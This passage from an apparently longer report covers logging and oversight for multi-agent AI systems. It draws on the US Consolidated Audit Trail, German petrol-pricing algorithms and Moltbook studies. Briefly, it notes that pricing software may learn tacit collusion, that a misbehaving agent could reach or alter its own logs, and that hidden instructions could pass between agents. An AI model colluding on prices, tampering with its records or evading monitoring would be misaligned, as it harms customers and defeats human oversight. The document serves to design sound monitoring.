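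Reconstructing the crash took far longer than the crash itself. Regulators published preliminary findings after twelve days. They published final findings on 30 September, almost five months after the crash, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010). For the preliminary report alone, the SEC examined data on over 19 billion shares and the best prices for more than 7,800 securities at each exchange in each millisecond, according to Euromoney's *CFTC and SEC review the flash crash* (2010).

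Even then, Varma (2010) complained in *Flash crash report is superficial and disappointing* that the final report had impressive graphs but few convincing answers. More complete records make an event easier to describe, but investigators may still disagree about its cause.

### One identifier for the life of an order

The difficulty in 2010 arose partly because each US exchange had its own audit trail, with its own rules. The SEC explained that regulators studying several markets had to obtain and merge large amounts of data from different organisations. Records can be merged only if they share enough fields, such as an order number, and regulators sometimes had to link them by hand.

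In 2012 the SEC ordered the exchanges and the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees brokers, to build the Consolidated Audit Trail. It covers shares and share options but not futures such as the E-mini. WilmerHale's *SEC Adopts the Consolidated Audit Trail Rule* attributes the decision partly to the 2010 Flash Crash. The SEC approved the plan in 2016, and the exchanges reported that the system was fully running only in July 2024.

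Records from different firms can be linked through order identifiers. Suppose an investor asks broker A to sell 1,000 shares. Broker A sends 600 to an exchange and 400 to broker B, which passes them to a second exchange. Each firm reports its own steps, with an identifier for the order at each handover. A central database then joins these identifiers into a chain and gives the chain a single number. The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) calls this the "daisy chain approach".

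Neither broker needs to know the order's full route, because each handles only the links next to it. A trace in a multi-agent deployment uses similar links, but one organisation usually controls all the software. The audit trail shows that competing firms can also produce linked records if someone can compel them to use the same format.

The trail also includes orders that traders changed or cancelled. An older system, electronic blue sheets, contains only completed trades, so it cannot reveal spoofing, in which a trader misleads others by placing orders it plans to cancel. An agent log that keeps only successful actions has a similar gap, because a withdrawn offer may still have changed what another agent did.

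### Clocks and delays

Linked records must also show the order of events reliably. FINRA's *6820. Clock Synchronization* requires brokers to keep most of their clocks within 50 milliseconds of an official atomic clock. For exchanges, the limit is 100 microseconds. If one broker's clock is 50 milliseconds fast and another's is 50 milliseconds slow, the records can show two events in the wrong order even if they happened almost 100 milliseconds apart. WatersTechnology's *Clock Synchronization for CAT Plan Still Lacking, Sources Say* reported doubts about whether such clocks would give accurate data.

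That error matters in high-frequency trading, but language-model agents usually take seconds per step, so the brokers' standard would be good enough for most of them. It would also be much better than the estimated times in the Hugging Face investigation.

The trail's data arrives too late to stop a crash. Firms have until 8 a.m. on the day after a trade to report it, and regulators receive corrected and linked data six days after the trade. In 2010, an automatic pause at the exchange helped halt the fall in the E-mini. Agent markets would likewise need a local way to stop activity, since they could not rely on a shared record for this.

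### What the audit trail costs

When the SEC approved the plan in 2016, it expected the system to cost about $55.8 million a year to run. The initial budget for 2025 was over $248 million. Later cuts brought the 2026 budget down to about $156 million, which is still almost three times the original estimate.

Trading activity explains much of the increase. The planners expected about 14.6 trillion records a year, but the system received 154 trillion events in 2024. Dividing the 2026 budget by that volume gives a cost of about $1 per million events. Recording one more event is therefore very cheap, and the bill comes from keeping all of them. (The figure leaves out what brokers and exchanges spend on preparing their reports.)

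The SEC has saved money partly by letting the system's operator delete data after three years and some option quotes after six months. Agent transcripts would cost more to store because they contain long texts, whereas trading records consist of short, standard fields. A shared record for agents would probably have to leave full transcripts with the agents' owners and collect only identifiers, times and types of action.

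### Privacy and legal status in 2026

Opponents object to the government collecting so much information about people not under suspicion. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Victory for liberty* calls the trail one of the most intrusive surveillance programmes in the financial sector. The American Securities Association, a trade group, argued that the trail's collection of personal data violated the Fourth Amendment, which restricts government searches.

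The SEC removed personal data in stages, and in January 2026 it ended the requirement to collect customer and account details. Each customer now appears as a code that regulators can follow across brokers, but they must ask a broker for the customer's name. This limits the harm from a leak while keeping each customer's trades linked. It does not guarantee anonymity, because someone who knows the time and size of a few of a person's trades might be able to find that person's code.

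FINRA (2026) defends the trail as essential to supervising the market. FINRA has a stake in the outcome, since one of its subsidiaries operates the trail.

Funding the Consolidated Audit Trail has caused as much conflict as the data it collects. In July 2025 a federal appeals court cancelled the SEC's funding scheme but left the system in place, according to Sidley's *Eleventh Circuit Vacates SEC’s 2023 Funding Order for the Consolidated Audit Trail* (2025). In March 2026 the SEC approved a temporary replacement, which splits the charge for each trade equally between the exchange, the buyer's broker and the seller's broker. The American Securities Association and the trading firm Citadel Securities are challenging that decision as well, with support from the Cato Institute (2026). The replacement allows the system to bill brokers only until 31 March 2028.

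On 20 November 2026, the SEC proposed taking direct control of the consolidated audit trail. According to National Law Review's *Letting the CAT in*, the SEC would replace the 2012 rule with a new one, under which firms would report much the same information to the SEC or a contractor. Congress would provide the money, but the SEC would recover it through fees on exchanges, which would probably pass them on to brokers and customers. The proposal keeps the trail's identifiers, clock rules and linking of orders. Current reporting duties continue while the SEC considers comments.

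### Pricing software at German petrol stations

Researchers can sometimes detect interaction between competitors' software without their internal logs. Since 2013, German petrol stations have had to report every price change to a unit of the national competition authority, which passes the prices to consumer apps. By mid-2017, automatic petrol-pricing software was widely available, but no public list identified the stations that used it.

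Assad, Clark and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, used the price reports to infer which stations had adopted pricing algorithms. They tested for sudden, lasting changes in how often a station changed its price, how large the changes were and how quickly it responded to a rival. They classified a station as an adopter if at least two of these measures changed at about the same time. For example, a station that changed its price four times a day and took an hour to follow a rival might suddenly start making nine changes a day and responding within ten minutes.

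Adoption raised margins by about 9% on average among stations with local competitors. (A margin here is the difference between the pump price and an estimate of the station's costs.) The more interesting result came from small markets:

| Stations in the local market | Stations that adopted | Change in margins |
|---|---|---|
| One | That station | No clear change |
| Two | One of them | No clear change |
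| Two | Both | About 28% higher |

If a station's margin were 8 cents a litre, a 28% increase would add about 2.2 cents a litre, or €1.12 on a 50-litre tank. The version published in 2024 also covers markets with three stations, where margins again rose only when all three had adopted.

This pattern helps separate interaction from similarity because the lone stations serve as a control. If the software charged more wherever an owner installed it, they should also have earned more. One station's log could not show the effect, which depends on whether its rival had adopted the software too. Margins in two-station markets began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted it. That would fit software that slowly learned not to undercut its rival, as in the laboratory pricing experiments.

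However, stations choose whether to adopt the software, and those that expect higher profits may be more willing to pay for it. To account for this, Assad and colleagues estimated the effect of adoption using only the variation that came from decisions at each brand's headquarters, a method economists call instrumental variables. If a brand introduces the software across the country, its station in a particular town becomes more likely to adopt it for reasons unrelated to that town.

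The method fails if headquarters changed something else at the same time, such as its general policy on margins. The inferred adoption dates may also be wrong for some stations, since a new manager could change the same pricing habits. The price reports also don't show what instructions the owners gave the software. The software might have learned to keep prices high, or a station's owner might have set a rule to match the rival's price and never go below it. The study is good evidence that joint adoption raised margins, but weaker evidence that the software learned this strategy without being given it.

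### What the Moltbook studies found

Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents, opened in late January 2026. Agents post, comment and vote in topic-based communities, much as people do on Reddit. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) cites the site's own counts of more than 2.8 million agents, 1.5 million posts and 12 million comments. Going by these counts, at least 1.3 million agents, or nearly half, had never written a post.

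Researchers often work with a small part of this material. *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis* (2026) aimed to collect 10,000 posts, but the site's limits on automated access reduced the sample to 3,050 posts (about 0.2% of the site's count) and 5,839 comments. The sample has roughly two comments per post, compared with eight across the site, so it may not represent ordinary discussions well.

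Attention on Moltbook is uneven. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) cites an analysis in which the top 10% of posts received 96.64% of all upvotes. It also cites a study by Manik, who found that 18.4% of posts contained language that urges readers to act.

Neither figure alone is evidence of coordination. Votes could be concentrated on a few posts because agents copy one another, because the site displays those posts first, or because agents running the same model have similar preferences. A post urging other agents to run a command does not show whether any of them ran it. The agents' owners have not published the logs that would show this.

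Other work casts doubt on how much the agents interact. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) found that more than nine in ten comments received no reply in data from the site's first days. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) found that agents adapted very little to those they interacted with. Much of what looks like conversation may therefore be agents posting without engaging with one another.

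### Why public posts cannot settle who was acting

Researchers do not agree on whether people take part in Moltbook. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* describes it as having no human users in the loop. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) says more cautiously that the site limits direct human participation "at the interface level" and that agents may operate autonomously.

The cautious description is easier to defend. Agents connect to the site through a programming interface, using a secret key, and anyone with a key can use a short script to send text that a person wrote. An owner can also tell an agent exactly what to say. Linking an agent to a human operator is optional, so one person may run many accounts.

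Different causes could produce identical public posts. If thirty agents begin praising an invented religion on the same day, one agent may have persuaded the others, which would be collective behaviour that nobody specified. Alternatively, the agents may run on the same model and have responded alike to the same news story, or a single owner may have told all thirty what to write.

A shuffled control, which compares each reply with comments from other threads on the same subject, could show whether the agents respond to one another, but not whether an owner wrote the replies. Anyone claiming that the religion emerged among the agents would need the agents' instructions, the identity of their owners and a record of what each agent read before it posted.

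### Identifiers for agents

Several proposals would supply part of this missing information. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) suggests giving each running instance of an AI system an identifier and attaching information that others may need, such as its history of incidents. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) considers identifiers alongside real-time monitoring and activity logs.

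An identifier has to name both the run and its owner. If it names only the run, nobody can tell that thirty agents belong to the same owner. Naming only the owner hides which run sent a message, as with OpenAI's shared credential. The Consolidated Audit Trail has separate codes for orders and customers for much the same reason.

Others must also be able to check the identifier. An agent can copy a name, so the owner or an outside issuer would need to sign the identifier cryptographically and keep the signing key away from the agent. The issuer must know who the owner is but does not have to tell everyone who deals with the agent. As with traders' codes, investigators could track a coded identifier and ask for the owner's name only when they have grounds to.

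Standards bodies have started work on parts of this. In October 2025, the OpenID Foundation, which maintains a widely used standard for logging in to websites, published *Identity Management for Agentic AI*. The paper argues that current methods can handle simple cases inside one organisation but are much less suitable for agents that act across several. In February 2026, NIST began an initiative on standards for AI agents that includes work on identity.

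Identity standards mostly help a system check whether an agent has permission to do something. They do not record which other agents influenced it. To record that influence, an agent would have to log the identifier of each message it acts on and attach that identifier to whatever it sends next, as brokers do when they pass on an order.

Getting everyone to take part would be harder than in finance. A broker that refuses to report can lose the right to trade, but almost anyone can run an agent, and a malicious owner has a reason to leave the identifier out. Websites and marketplaces could require the identifier before an agent buys, sells or posts. This would be most practical on sites that already check their users. It would also exclude some harmless agents whose owners want to remain anonymous.

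### Who should hold shared records

Organisations could share records in several ways, each with a precedent.

| Arrangement | Precedent | Speed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owners keep their records and answer requests | Electronic blue sheets | Ten business days | An investigator must know whom to ask |
| A central body collects and links the records | Consolidated Audit Trail | Six days for linked data | Cost, and the power of whoever holds the data |
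| Owners compare selected identifiers | OpenAI and Hugging Face | As soon as both agree | Finds only items that appear in both sets of records |

Shared incident reports would be cheaper than any of these. In February 2025, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) published a common format for reporting AI incidents, which should make reports from different countries easier to compare. Such reports help people notice similar harms in several places. But a company files one only after it has recognised an incident, and in cases like the credit agents at several banks, each company may see nothing to report.

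Commercial secrecy is a serious obstacle to collecting data centrally. A pricing agent's instructions and reasoning reveal its owner's strategy, and even prices alone can be sensitive. In Germany, public price reports help drivers find cheap petrol and made the study by Assad and colleagues possible. But they also let a station's software detect almost immediately that a rival has undercut it and retaliate quickly, which makes high prices easier to maintain. Where customers don't need the data immediately, it would be safer to give it to a supervisor first and publish it later, if at all.

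A central holder also gains power over everyone who reports to it. The SEC restricts the audit trail to regulatory purposes, and in 2026 it asked for advice on how to prevent an official from using the trail to target someone out of personal or political hostility. Industry control also has problems. FINRA complained that four groups of related exchanges held 21 of the 27 votes on the trail's governing committee, while brokers, who supply much of the data and the money, had none. If a large AI company or cloud provider held the records of everyone's agents, it could learn who its rivals' customers were and how those customers used their agents.

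For most agents, the drawbacks of a central database currently seem to outweigh the benefits. Owners could instead use common identifiers and accurate clocks, keep their own logs for a fixed period, and hand over the relevant part when an investigator has a specific reason to ask. A central record is easier to justify in a market where a few companies' agents could do great damage quickly and a regulator already has the power to demand data.

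Comparing identifiers is a useful first step when two companies suspect a connection. They can convert each identifier into a code with the same one-way formula and exchange only the codes, so that neither sees the other's full list. This is reasonably safe for long random identifiers but not for email addresses or short account numbers, because the other company could run every likely value through the formula and look for matches. Comparing identifiers also would not uncover sellers whose agents keep prices high without exchanging anything, since their records may have no identifiers in common. A supervisor would need the prices themselves to find those sellers.

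## What organisations log now, and what a system-level record adds

An organisation that runs all its own agents can decide what each one logs and combine the logs without help from a regulator or a rival. But most current logging tools follow one request at a time, so they are good for finding out why a task failed but poor for detecting when two otherwise unrelated tasks affected each other.

### Common names that are still changing

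Two logs are easy to join only if they use the same names for the same things. OpenTelemetry, a toolkit for recording what software does, publishes naming rules called semantic conventions. According to Greptime's *How OpenTelemetry Traces LLM Calls, Agent Reasoning, and MCP Tools* (2026), OpenTelemetry's working group on generative AI began in April 2024 with conventions for single calls to a model, and has since added agents, tools and answer-quality scores.

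The toolkit is mature. Datadog (2026), which sells monitoring software, reported in May that OpenTelemetry had graduated from the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, which hosts the project. But the AI conventions still have the status "Development", which means that names and structures may change. OpenTelemetry's *Moved* directs readers to a separate repository, where Wang's *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (2026) found no official release as of 21 August. In October, Fngi's *Day 29｜展望* (2026) still described the conventions as unstable, and as less developed for groups of agents than for single model calls.

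Fngi warns that when a software update renames a field, a dashboard that filters by the old name may lose part of its data without reporting an error. The same problem arises when products use different names for the same field. The conventions put the model's provider in `gen_ai.provider.name`, but Cloudflare's *OpenTelemetry*, which documents a gateway that passes requests to models, lists `gen_ai.model.provider`. A search for the standard name would miss every request that went through the gateway, unless an engineer had translated the names first.

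### What the standard fields identify

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* requires only the operation type and provider for every agent call. Software should also include fields for the agent's name, identifier and version, the conversation, and the model when that information is available.

The agent identifier belongs to an agent, not a run, so if a company starts 1,000 runs of one assistant, all of them may carry the same identifier. An engineer would then have to tell them apart by trace or conversation.

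*The OTel GenAI spec has an implicit reader*, a commentary by the software vendor TinyFish, points out that the spec's fields identify the software but not who authorised it to act or whether company policy permitted a given tool call. Parent links partly fill this gap by showing that a planner's step led to a worker's step, but they don't show on whose authority the planner was acting.

The conventions include a field for data sources, such as databases and document collections, but OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* recommends filling it with the identifier the AI system uses, not the storage system's own name. If one team calls a database "customers" and another calls it "crm-main", their agents will appear to use different resources unless the software also fills in optional database fields.

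By default, OpenTelemetry does not record prompts, replies, tool arguments or tool results, because of storage costs, regulation and the need to control access to user data separately. For live systems that handle sensitive data or a lot of text, it recommends storing the text elsewhere and putting a reference to it in the trace. These defaults are sensible for privacy, but without tool arguments an engineer may be able to see from a trace that a run used a file tool at 10:15 and not which file it opened, which is too little to build an interaction graph.

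More agents will soon produce traces in this format. *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack* (Smith, 2026) reports that Anthropic began a public beta in October that lets developers send traces of Claude agents to the monitoring tools they already use.

### Guidance from AWS and Microsoft, and Anthropic's practice

AWS describes five levels of maturity in monitoring agents:

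| Level | What the organisation does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Measures its servers but not its agents' reasoning or tool calls |
| 2 | Traces its main agent workflows and sets fixed alerts |
| 3 | Passes identifiers between agents, so that it can follow a whole workflow, and collects baselines |
| 4 | Sorts anomalies by type and keeps audit records that nobody can alter |
| 5 | Repairs known problems automatically and predicts others |

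The levels concern agents and workflows, and AWS recommends a separate behavioural baseline for each agent. A company could fit the description of level 5 and still have no record linking two workflows that share a file. Microsoft's guidance comes closer to system-level observability because it covers messages and coordination between agents, but it does not specify which fields to record or how to measure coordination.

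In Anthropic's account of its research system, users complained that agents were missing obvious information, and engineers couldn't tell whether the cause was a bad search, a poor source or a broken tool until they added full tracing. Anthropic also reports that agents in early versions started 50 subagents for simple queries and distracted one another with too many updates. Counting subagents and messages per request would reveal both faults without recording any text, but it would not reveal the duplicated searches on the semiconductor shortage.

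The system's simple structure also makes unexpected interactions easier to detect. The lead agent creates its subagents and waits for each set to finish, and the subagents cannot coordinate with each other. Every link in an interaction graph should therefore run between the lead agent and a subagent, so a direct link between two subagents would be easy to spot. Unexpected links are harder to identify when agents may message anyone.

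### AgentTrace

*AgentTrace* (AlSayyad, Huang and Pal, 2026) presents a logging package that records more than the standard agent fields. The package wraps an agent's functions to log one entry when each call starts and another when it finishes or fails. It also extracts any reasoning the model provides and records requests to websites, databases, caches and file systems. Every entry has a trace identifier, a span identifier and a timestamp.

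AgentTrace is useful for groups of agents because it automatically records reads and writes. Runs from different requests still have different trace identifiers, so an engineer would have to add a step that joins them. AlSayyad and colleagues say the package adds little overhead, but they report no measurements and do not test whether its logs help anyone detect a problem.

The package's log files are append-only, so it adds entries and never rewrites them. But the package runs inside the same program as the agent, so a misbehaving agent that can run commands there might still access the files. A logging failure never stops the agent. That suits a shopping assistant, but an organisation might prefer to stop an agent with access to payments or security tools if its logging fails.

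### How many organisations trace their agents

Surveys give little direct evidence of what organisations log, because their headline figures mostly concern opinions and spending plans. For example, in a chart by the analyst firm Futurum, based on 139 responses, 37.4% of organisations named AI observability as a buying priority and 23.7% named distributed tracing. The first figure has a margin of error of about eight percentage points because the sample is small.

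Dynatrace, a monitoring company, reports from its own survey that people verify 69% of the decisions AI agents make, and that logs and traces are among the most common ways to validate them. But a person who approves decisions one at a time may never compare one agent's decisions with another's.

Other surveys ask about AI as a tool for monitoring software, so their figures don't show how many organisations trace agents. Grafana Labs' *AI in observability in 2026* (2026) draws on more than 1,300 respondents, and 92% see value in using AI to find anomalies and other problems early. Greptime cites an Elastic report that 85% of organisations use generative AI in their observability work. Grafana Labs and Elastic both sell monitoring products. Even a reliable count of organisations that trace agents would not show how many can link one agent's trace to another's.

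### Why traces miss links between requests

Some products already combine several traces. IDM's *AI Workflows Get New Visibility from Honeycomb* describes a single timeline that shows the work of many agents across many traces. Honeycomb requires every step to carry a conversation identifier and groups the steps by it. This joins the traces of one conversation but does not link two conversations that use the same file.

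Traces of tool calls have a similar limit. Many agents connect to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard. Greptime explains that an agent and a tool server used to produce separate traces of the same call, and that newer conventions place the server's step under the agent's if both sides pass the trace identifier along. But two agents working on different requests still have separate traces when they use the same server, even if one agent changed the data that the other received.

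OpenTelemetry also lets software add a link between steps in different traces. But the software needs both identifiers when it creates the link, and a program that opens a file usually has no record of which run wrote it. The file store can supply that information.

### Building a link from an access log

Suppose a purchasing team's agent, run A, updates a supplier list, and the file store saves the result as version 3. Later, a marketing agent, run B, reads version 3 for an unrelated task. The store's access log records both the write and the read. A database query matches each read to the write that created that version of the file. If the write and the read came from different runs, the query adds a link from the writer to the reader, in this case from A to B.

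Three more runs make the method's value clearer. Each of the five runs in this log serves a different request:

| Order | Run and team | Action | File and version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, purchasing | Writes | Supplier list, version 3 |
| 2 | B, marketing | Reads | Supplier list, version 3 |
| 3 | C, finance | Reads | Supplier list, version 3 |
| 4 | B, marketing | Writes | Price sheet, version 7 |
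| 5 | D, sales | Reads | Price sheet, version 7 |
| 6 | C, finance | Writes | Supplier list, version 4 |
| 7 | E, legal | Reads | Supplier list, version 4 |
| 8 | D, sales | Writes | Sales forecast, version 2 |
| 9 | A, purchasing | Reads | Sales forecast, version 2 |

The query produces five links: A to B, A to C, B to D, C to E, and D back to A. None of the five traces contains any of these links.

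The path from A through B and D back to A is a loop. If run A enters too low a supplier price, marketing may cut the selling price, sales may forecast higher demand, and purchasing may order more stock. Each transcript would show an agent making reasonable use of a file. An engineer can use the loop to identify which three transcripts to read together, though it does not prove that an error spread this way.

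The graph is also useful after someone finds an error. If version 3 of the supplier list was wrong, the mistake could have reached all four other runs, including D and E, which never opened that version. Without the graph, a search for readers of version 3 would find only B and C.

Other problems have recognisable shapes. Wang and colleagues' survey of agent operations describes "message storms", in which agents exhaust resources by communicating too much, and endless chains of delegation. A message storm would appear as a sudden increase in links, and endless delegation as a path that keeps getting longer.

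### Where the join can go wrong

The query has to match versions and times as well as file names. If it matched only file names, it would return seven links from the same log. The extra links would run from A to E, although E read version 4, and from C to B, although C wrote its version after B had finished reading.

Tracing influence through versions can also miss a link. If run C had added a line to the supplier list without reading it first, the query would link C to E but not A to C, even though most of the text that E read came from A. The log should therefore record which earlier version each new version builds on.

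The store's log also doesn't record reads of copies kept elsewhere. If marketing's software keeps its own copy of the list and other runs read that, the store's log contains only the first read, so the team would have to log access to the copy as well. Agents can learn something from a list of file names or a refused request, so these need log entries too.

The query also requires knowing which run made each request. An access log cannot show this if runs share a credential, as many of OpenAI's runs did until July.

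### The fields a system-level record needs

The table lists the fields that would let an organisation build such graphs and trust them. The last column describes the OpenTelemetry conventions as of April 2026, before they moved.

| Field | Question it answers | In the conventions? |
|---|---|---|
| Run identifier | Which execution did this? | Partly, through trace and conversation identifiers |
| Versions of the model, prompt and tools | Did an update change the behaviour? | Model and agent versions, where available |
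| Owner and task identifiers | Who is responsible, and what was the run supposed to do? | No standard owner field |
| Delegator | Which person or agent handed over the task? | Only as a parent link inside a trace |
| Individual credential | Which run really made the request, and can staff block it alone? | No |
| Messages sent and received, with both runs' identifiers | Who could have told whom? | Text is optional, with no field that pairs sender and recipient |
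| Reads and writes of shared resources, with versions | Who used something that another run made? | Partly, without versions |
| Denied attempts | What did the run try and fail to do? | Partly, as an error type |
| Ordered times | Which event came first? | Start and end times, which depend on each machine's clock |
| A copy the agent cannot alter | Can a reviewer trust the record? | No, this depends on how the organisation stores its logs |

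Individual credentials and versioned reads and writes should come first, because they are hard to reconstruct afterwards, as the July investigators found.

The log entry for a denied request should include the resource and the rule that blocked the request, in addition to the error code. If ten runs each fail once to open the same restricted folder, each transcript looks unremarkable on its own, but counting denials by folder reveals the pattern.

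The organisation can protect the record by sending each entry to a separate system as soon as the event happens, using a credential that can add entries but not change or delete them. It can then also check the transcripts against the store's log. If the store recorded a write that a run's transcript does not contain, the transcript is incomplete or someone has altered it. The check fails if the agent can reach both systems.

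### What sampling removes

Organisations that cannot afford to keep every trace often keep a random sample. Tracing tools normally keep or discard a whole trace, so a planner and its workers survive together. Two runs that serve unrelated requests do not have this protection. If the software keeps each trace with a probability of 10%, independently of the others, both ends of an interaction survive only 1% of the time:

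| What survives | Calculation | Share of interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Both traces | 0.1 × 0.1 | 1% |
| One of the two | 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 | 18% |
| Neither | 0.9 × 0.9 | 81% |

Larger patterns are even less likely to survive sampling. The loop between A, B and D needs three traces and survives one time in 1,000, while all five traces survive one time in 100,000. To keep even half of the links between pairs of unrelated traces, the company would have to keep about 71% of its traces. Random sampling therefore removes most of the unplanned links and leaves the planned ones intact.

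Keeping only traces that contain errors would not help, since all five runs finished normally. It is also hard to decide at the start of a step whether to keep it. For tool calls, the only field specifically meant to be available at that moment under OpenTelemetry is the type of operation. A rule could keep all tool calls, but it could not reliably select them by which file the agent was about to open.

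A better approach is to treat interaction metadata separately from text. The metadata consists of short fields such as the run, the file, the version and the time. The table compares some options, assuming that each link joins two otherwise unrelated runs:

| What the organisation keeps | Links it can still find | Links with text from both runs |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of traces, with their text | 1% | 1% |
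| Access records for 10% of files, without text | 10% | None |
| All interaction metadata, and text from 10% of runs | 100% | 1% |
| All interaction metadata, and text from 10% of connected groups | 100% | About 10% |
| All interaction metadata, and all text for 30 days | 100% | 100% for 30 days |

Sampling by file keeps both ends of each link, but if agents are using one unauthorised message board, there is a 90% chance that the sample leaves it out. Logging metadata for every run avoids this. Sampling text by connected group is also better than sampling it by run, although the organisation has to hold all the text briefly until it knows which runs are connected. It may also have to limit each group to runs within two links of one another, because a popular file could otherwise connect almost every run.

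OpenTelemetry's conventions allow software to send text to outside storage whether or not the sampling rule keeps the trace. The organisation should save the run's identifier with the text, because a reference stored only in the trace is lost if the trace is discarded.

Srikumar and Nguyen recommend monitoring agents according to risk, which makes sense for text and human review but not for interaction metadata. If a low-risk agent summarises meetings and an agent that checks loan applications reads the summaries, an error or hidden instruction in a summary could affect a loan. The company can discover that connection only if it also logs the low-risk agent's writes.

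### Storage

Srikumar and Nguyen argue that a bank could not practically keep every model call, reasoning step, tool call and interaction, but they give no storage figures. A rough calculation suggests that text would take up most of the storage, and that much of this text would be repeated.

Suppose a company has 10,000 agent runs a day, each with 100 model calls and 100 reads, writes or messages. Each model call adds 4 kilobytes of new text, and the record of each read, write or message takes half a kilobyte. A model usually receives the conversation so far with every call, so software that saves the full input each time saves the first piece of text 100 times, the second 99 times and so on, for a total of 5,050 pieces per run instead of 100.

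| What the company stores | Per run | Per day |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction metadata | 50 kilobytes | 0.5 gigabytes |
| Each piece of text once | 400 kilobytes | 4 gigabytes |
| The full input of every call | 20.2 megabytes | 202 gigabytes |

In this example, storing each piece of text once reduces the space the text needs by a factor of about 50, and the metadata for every run takes an eighth as much space as the deduplicated text. The proportions will differ for other agents, especially those that handle images or compress their conversation history.

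The US trading audit trail costs about $1 per million events, which gives a rough idea of the price of metadata. At that rate, this company's million interaction records a day would cost about $365 a year. A small company cannot expect a unit cost as low as that of a system handling trillions of events, but even at 100 times the price the bill would be $36,500 a year.

Having a model read transcripts can cost far more than storing them. The July investigators used about $300 of model credits per transcript, which would come to $3 million a day at 10,000 runs a day. Routine monitoring would be much less thorough and much cheaper, but the difference between reading and storage costs is still a good reason to use metadata to choose which transcripts a model should read closely.

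The volume of text and records is likely to grow. Anthropic found that multi-agent systems used about 15 times as many tokens as ordinary chats. According to Srikumar and Nguyen, the share of agents' tools that act directly, for example by editing files or making payments, rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. More such actions mean more writes that other agents may later read.

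### Engineers and reviewers

Someone has to add logging code to each agent framework, the software on which developers build agents. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) says that this takes substantial engineering time for each new framework and that the work continues as the framework changes. The project is testing a team of agents that inspects a framework, writes the logging code and checks its output against the conventions, while engineers review the plan and the code. This could considerably reduce the engineering time needed. But checking against the conventions cannot detect that a log is missing a field the conventions don't include, such as an individual credential.

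In Grafana Labs' 2026 survey, 38% of respondents named complexity or overhead as their biggest concern about observability, the most common answer. A company that tries to add all ten fields to every system at once may finish none of them, so it could start with one shared store that many teams use.

Reviewing alerts takes people as well as software. If the graph shows 20 unexpected links between teams each day and each takes 15 minutes to check, one person needs five hours a day to review them. Keeping one reviewer on duty at all times takes at least 4.2 full-time staff, since a week has 168 hours and a full-time employee works about 40 of them. Holidays and illness raise the number to five or more.

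Reviewers also need to understand the work they are reviewing. Srikumar and Nguyen give the example of a possible compliance violation at a bank, where someone must decide whether an agent made a defensible judgement or discriminated against a customer. Reviewing a link between two teams may require knowledge of both, and the software can use the owner and task fields to send the case to people from those teams instead of to a general queue.

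### Personal data and retention

Text from agents contains customers' names, orders and complaints, and metadata can be sensitive too. A record that an employee's agent opened a file called "redundancy plan" is revealing even without the file's contents. Over several months, an interaction graph may also show which colleagues work together and at what hours.

A company can reduce these risks by replacing the names of people and files with codes, as the US trading audit trail does for customers. An analyst can still find the loop between A, B and D. In a small team, however, it may be easy to guess who each code refers to.

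Protection against tampering can conflict with privacy. For its fourth level, AWS recommends filtering out personal data, then storing records in a mode that prevents anyone from changing or deleting them before a set date. If the filter misses a name, the company cannot delete it until that date. A safer design would lock only the coded metadata and keep the text in a store where authorised staff can delete individual entries and the system records each deletion.

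Metadata and text also need different retention periods. Detecting gradual changes, such as a year of rising prices, requires old metadata more often than old text. In the storage example, two years of metadata would take 365 gigabytes and 30 days of text another 120 gigabytes. Keeping the full input of every call for six months would take about 37,000 gigabytes. Where the EU AI Act's six-month minimum for logs applies, the company must check which records the minimum covers before choosing a shorter period.

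While an investigation prompted by an alert is open, the system should stop automatically deleting text from the run in question and every run connected to it, including other teams' runs. Otherwise, an investigator who starts with run B on day 29 may lose run A's transcript the next day.
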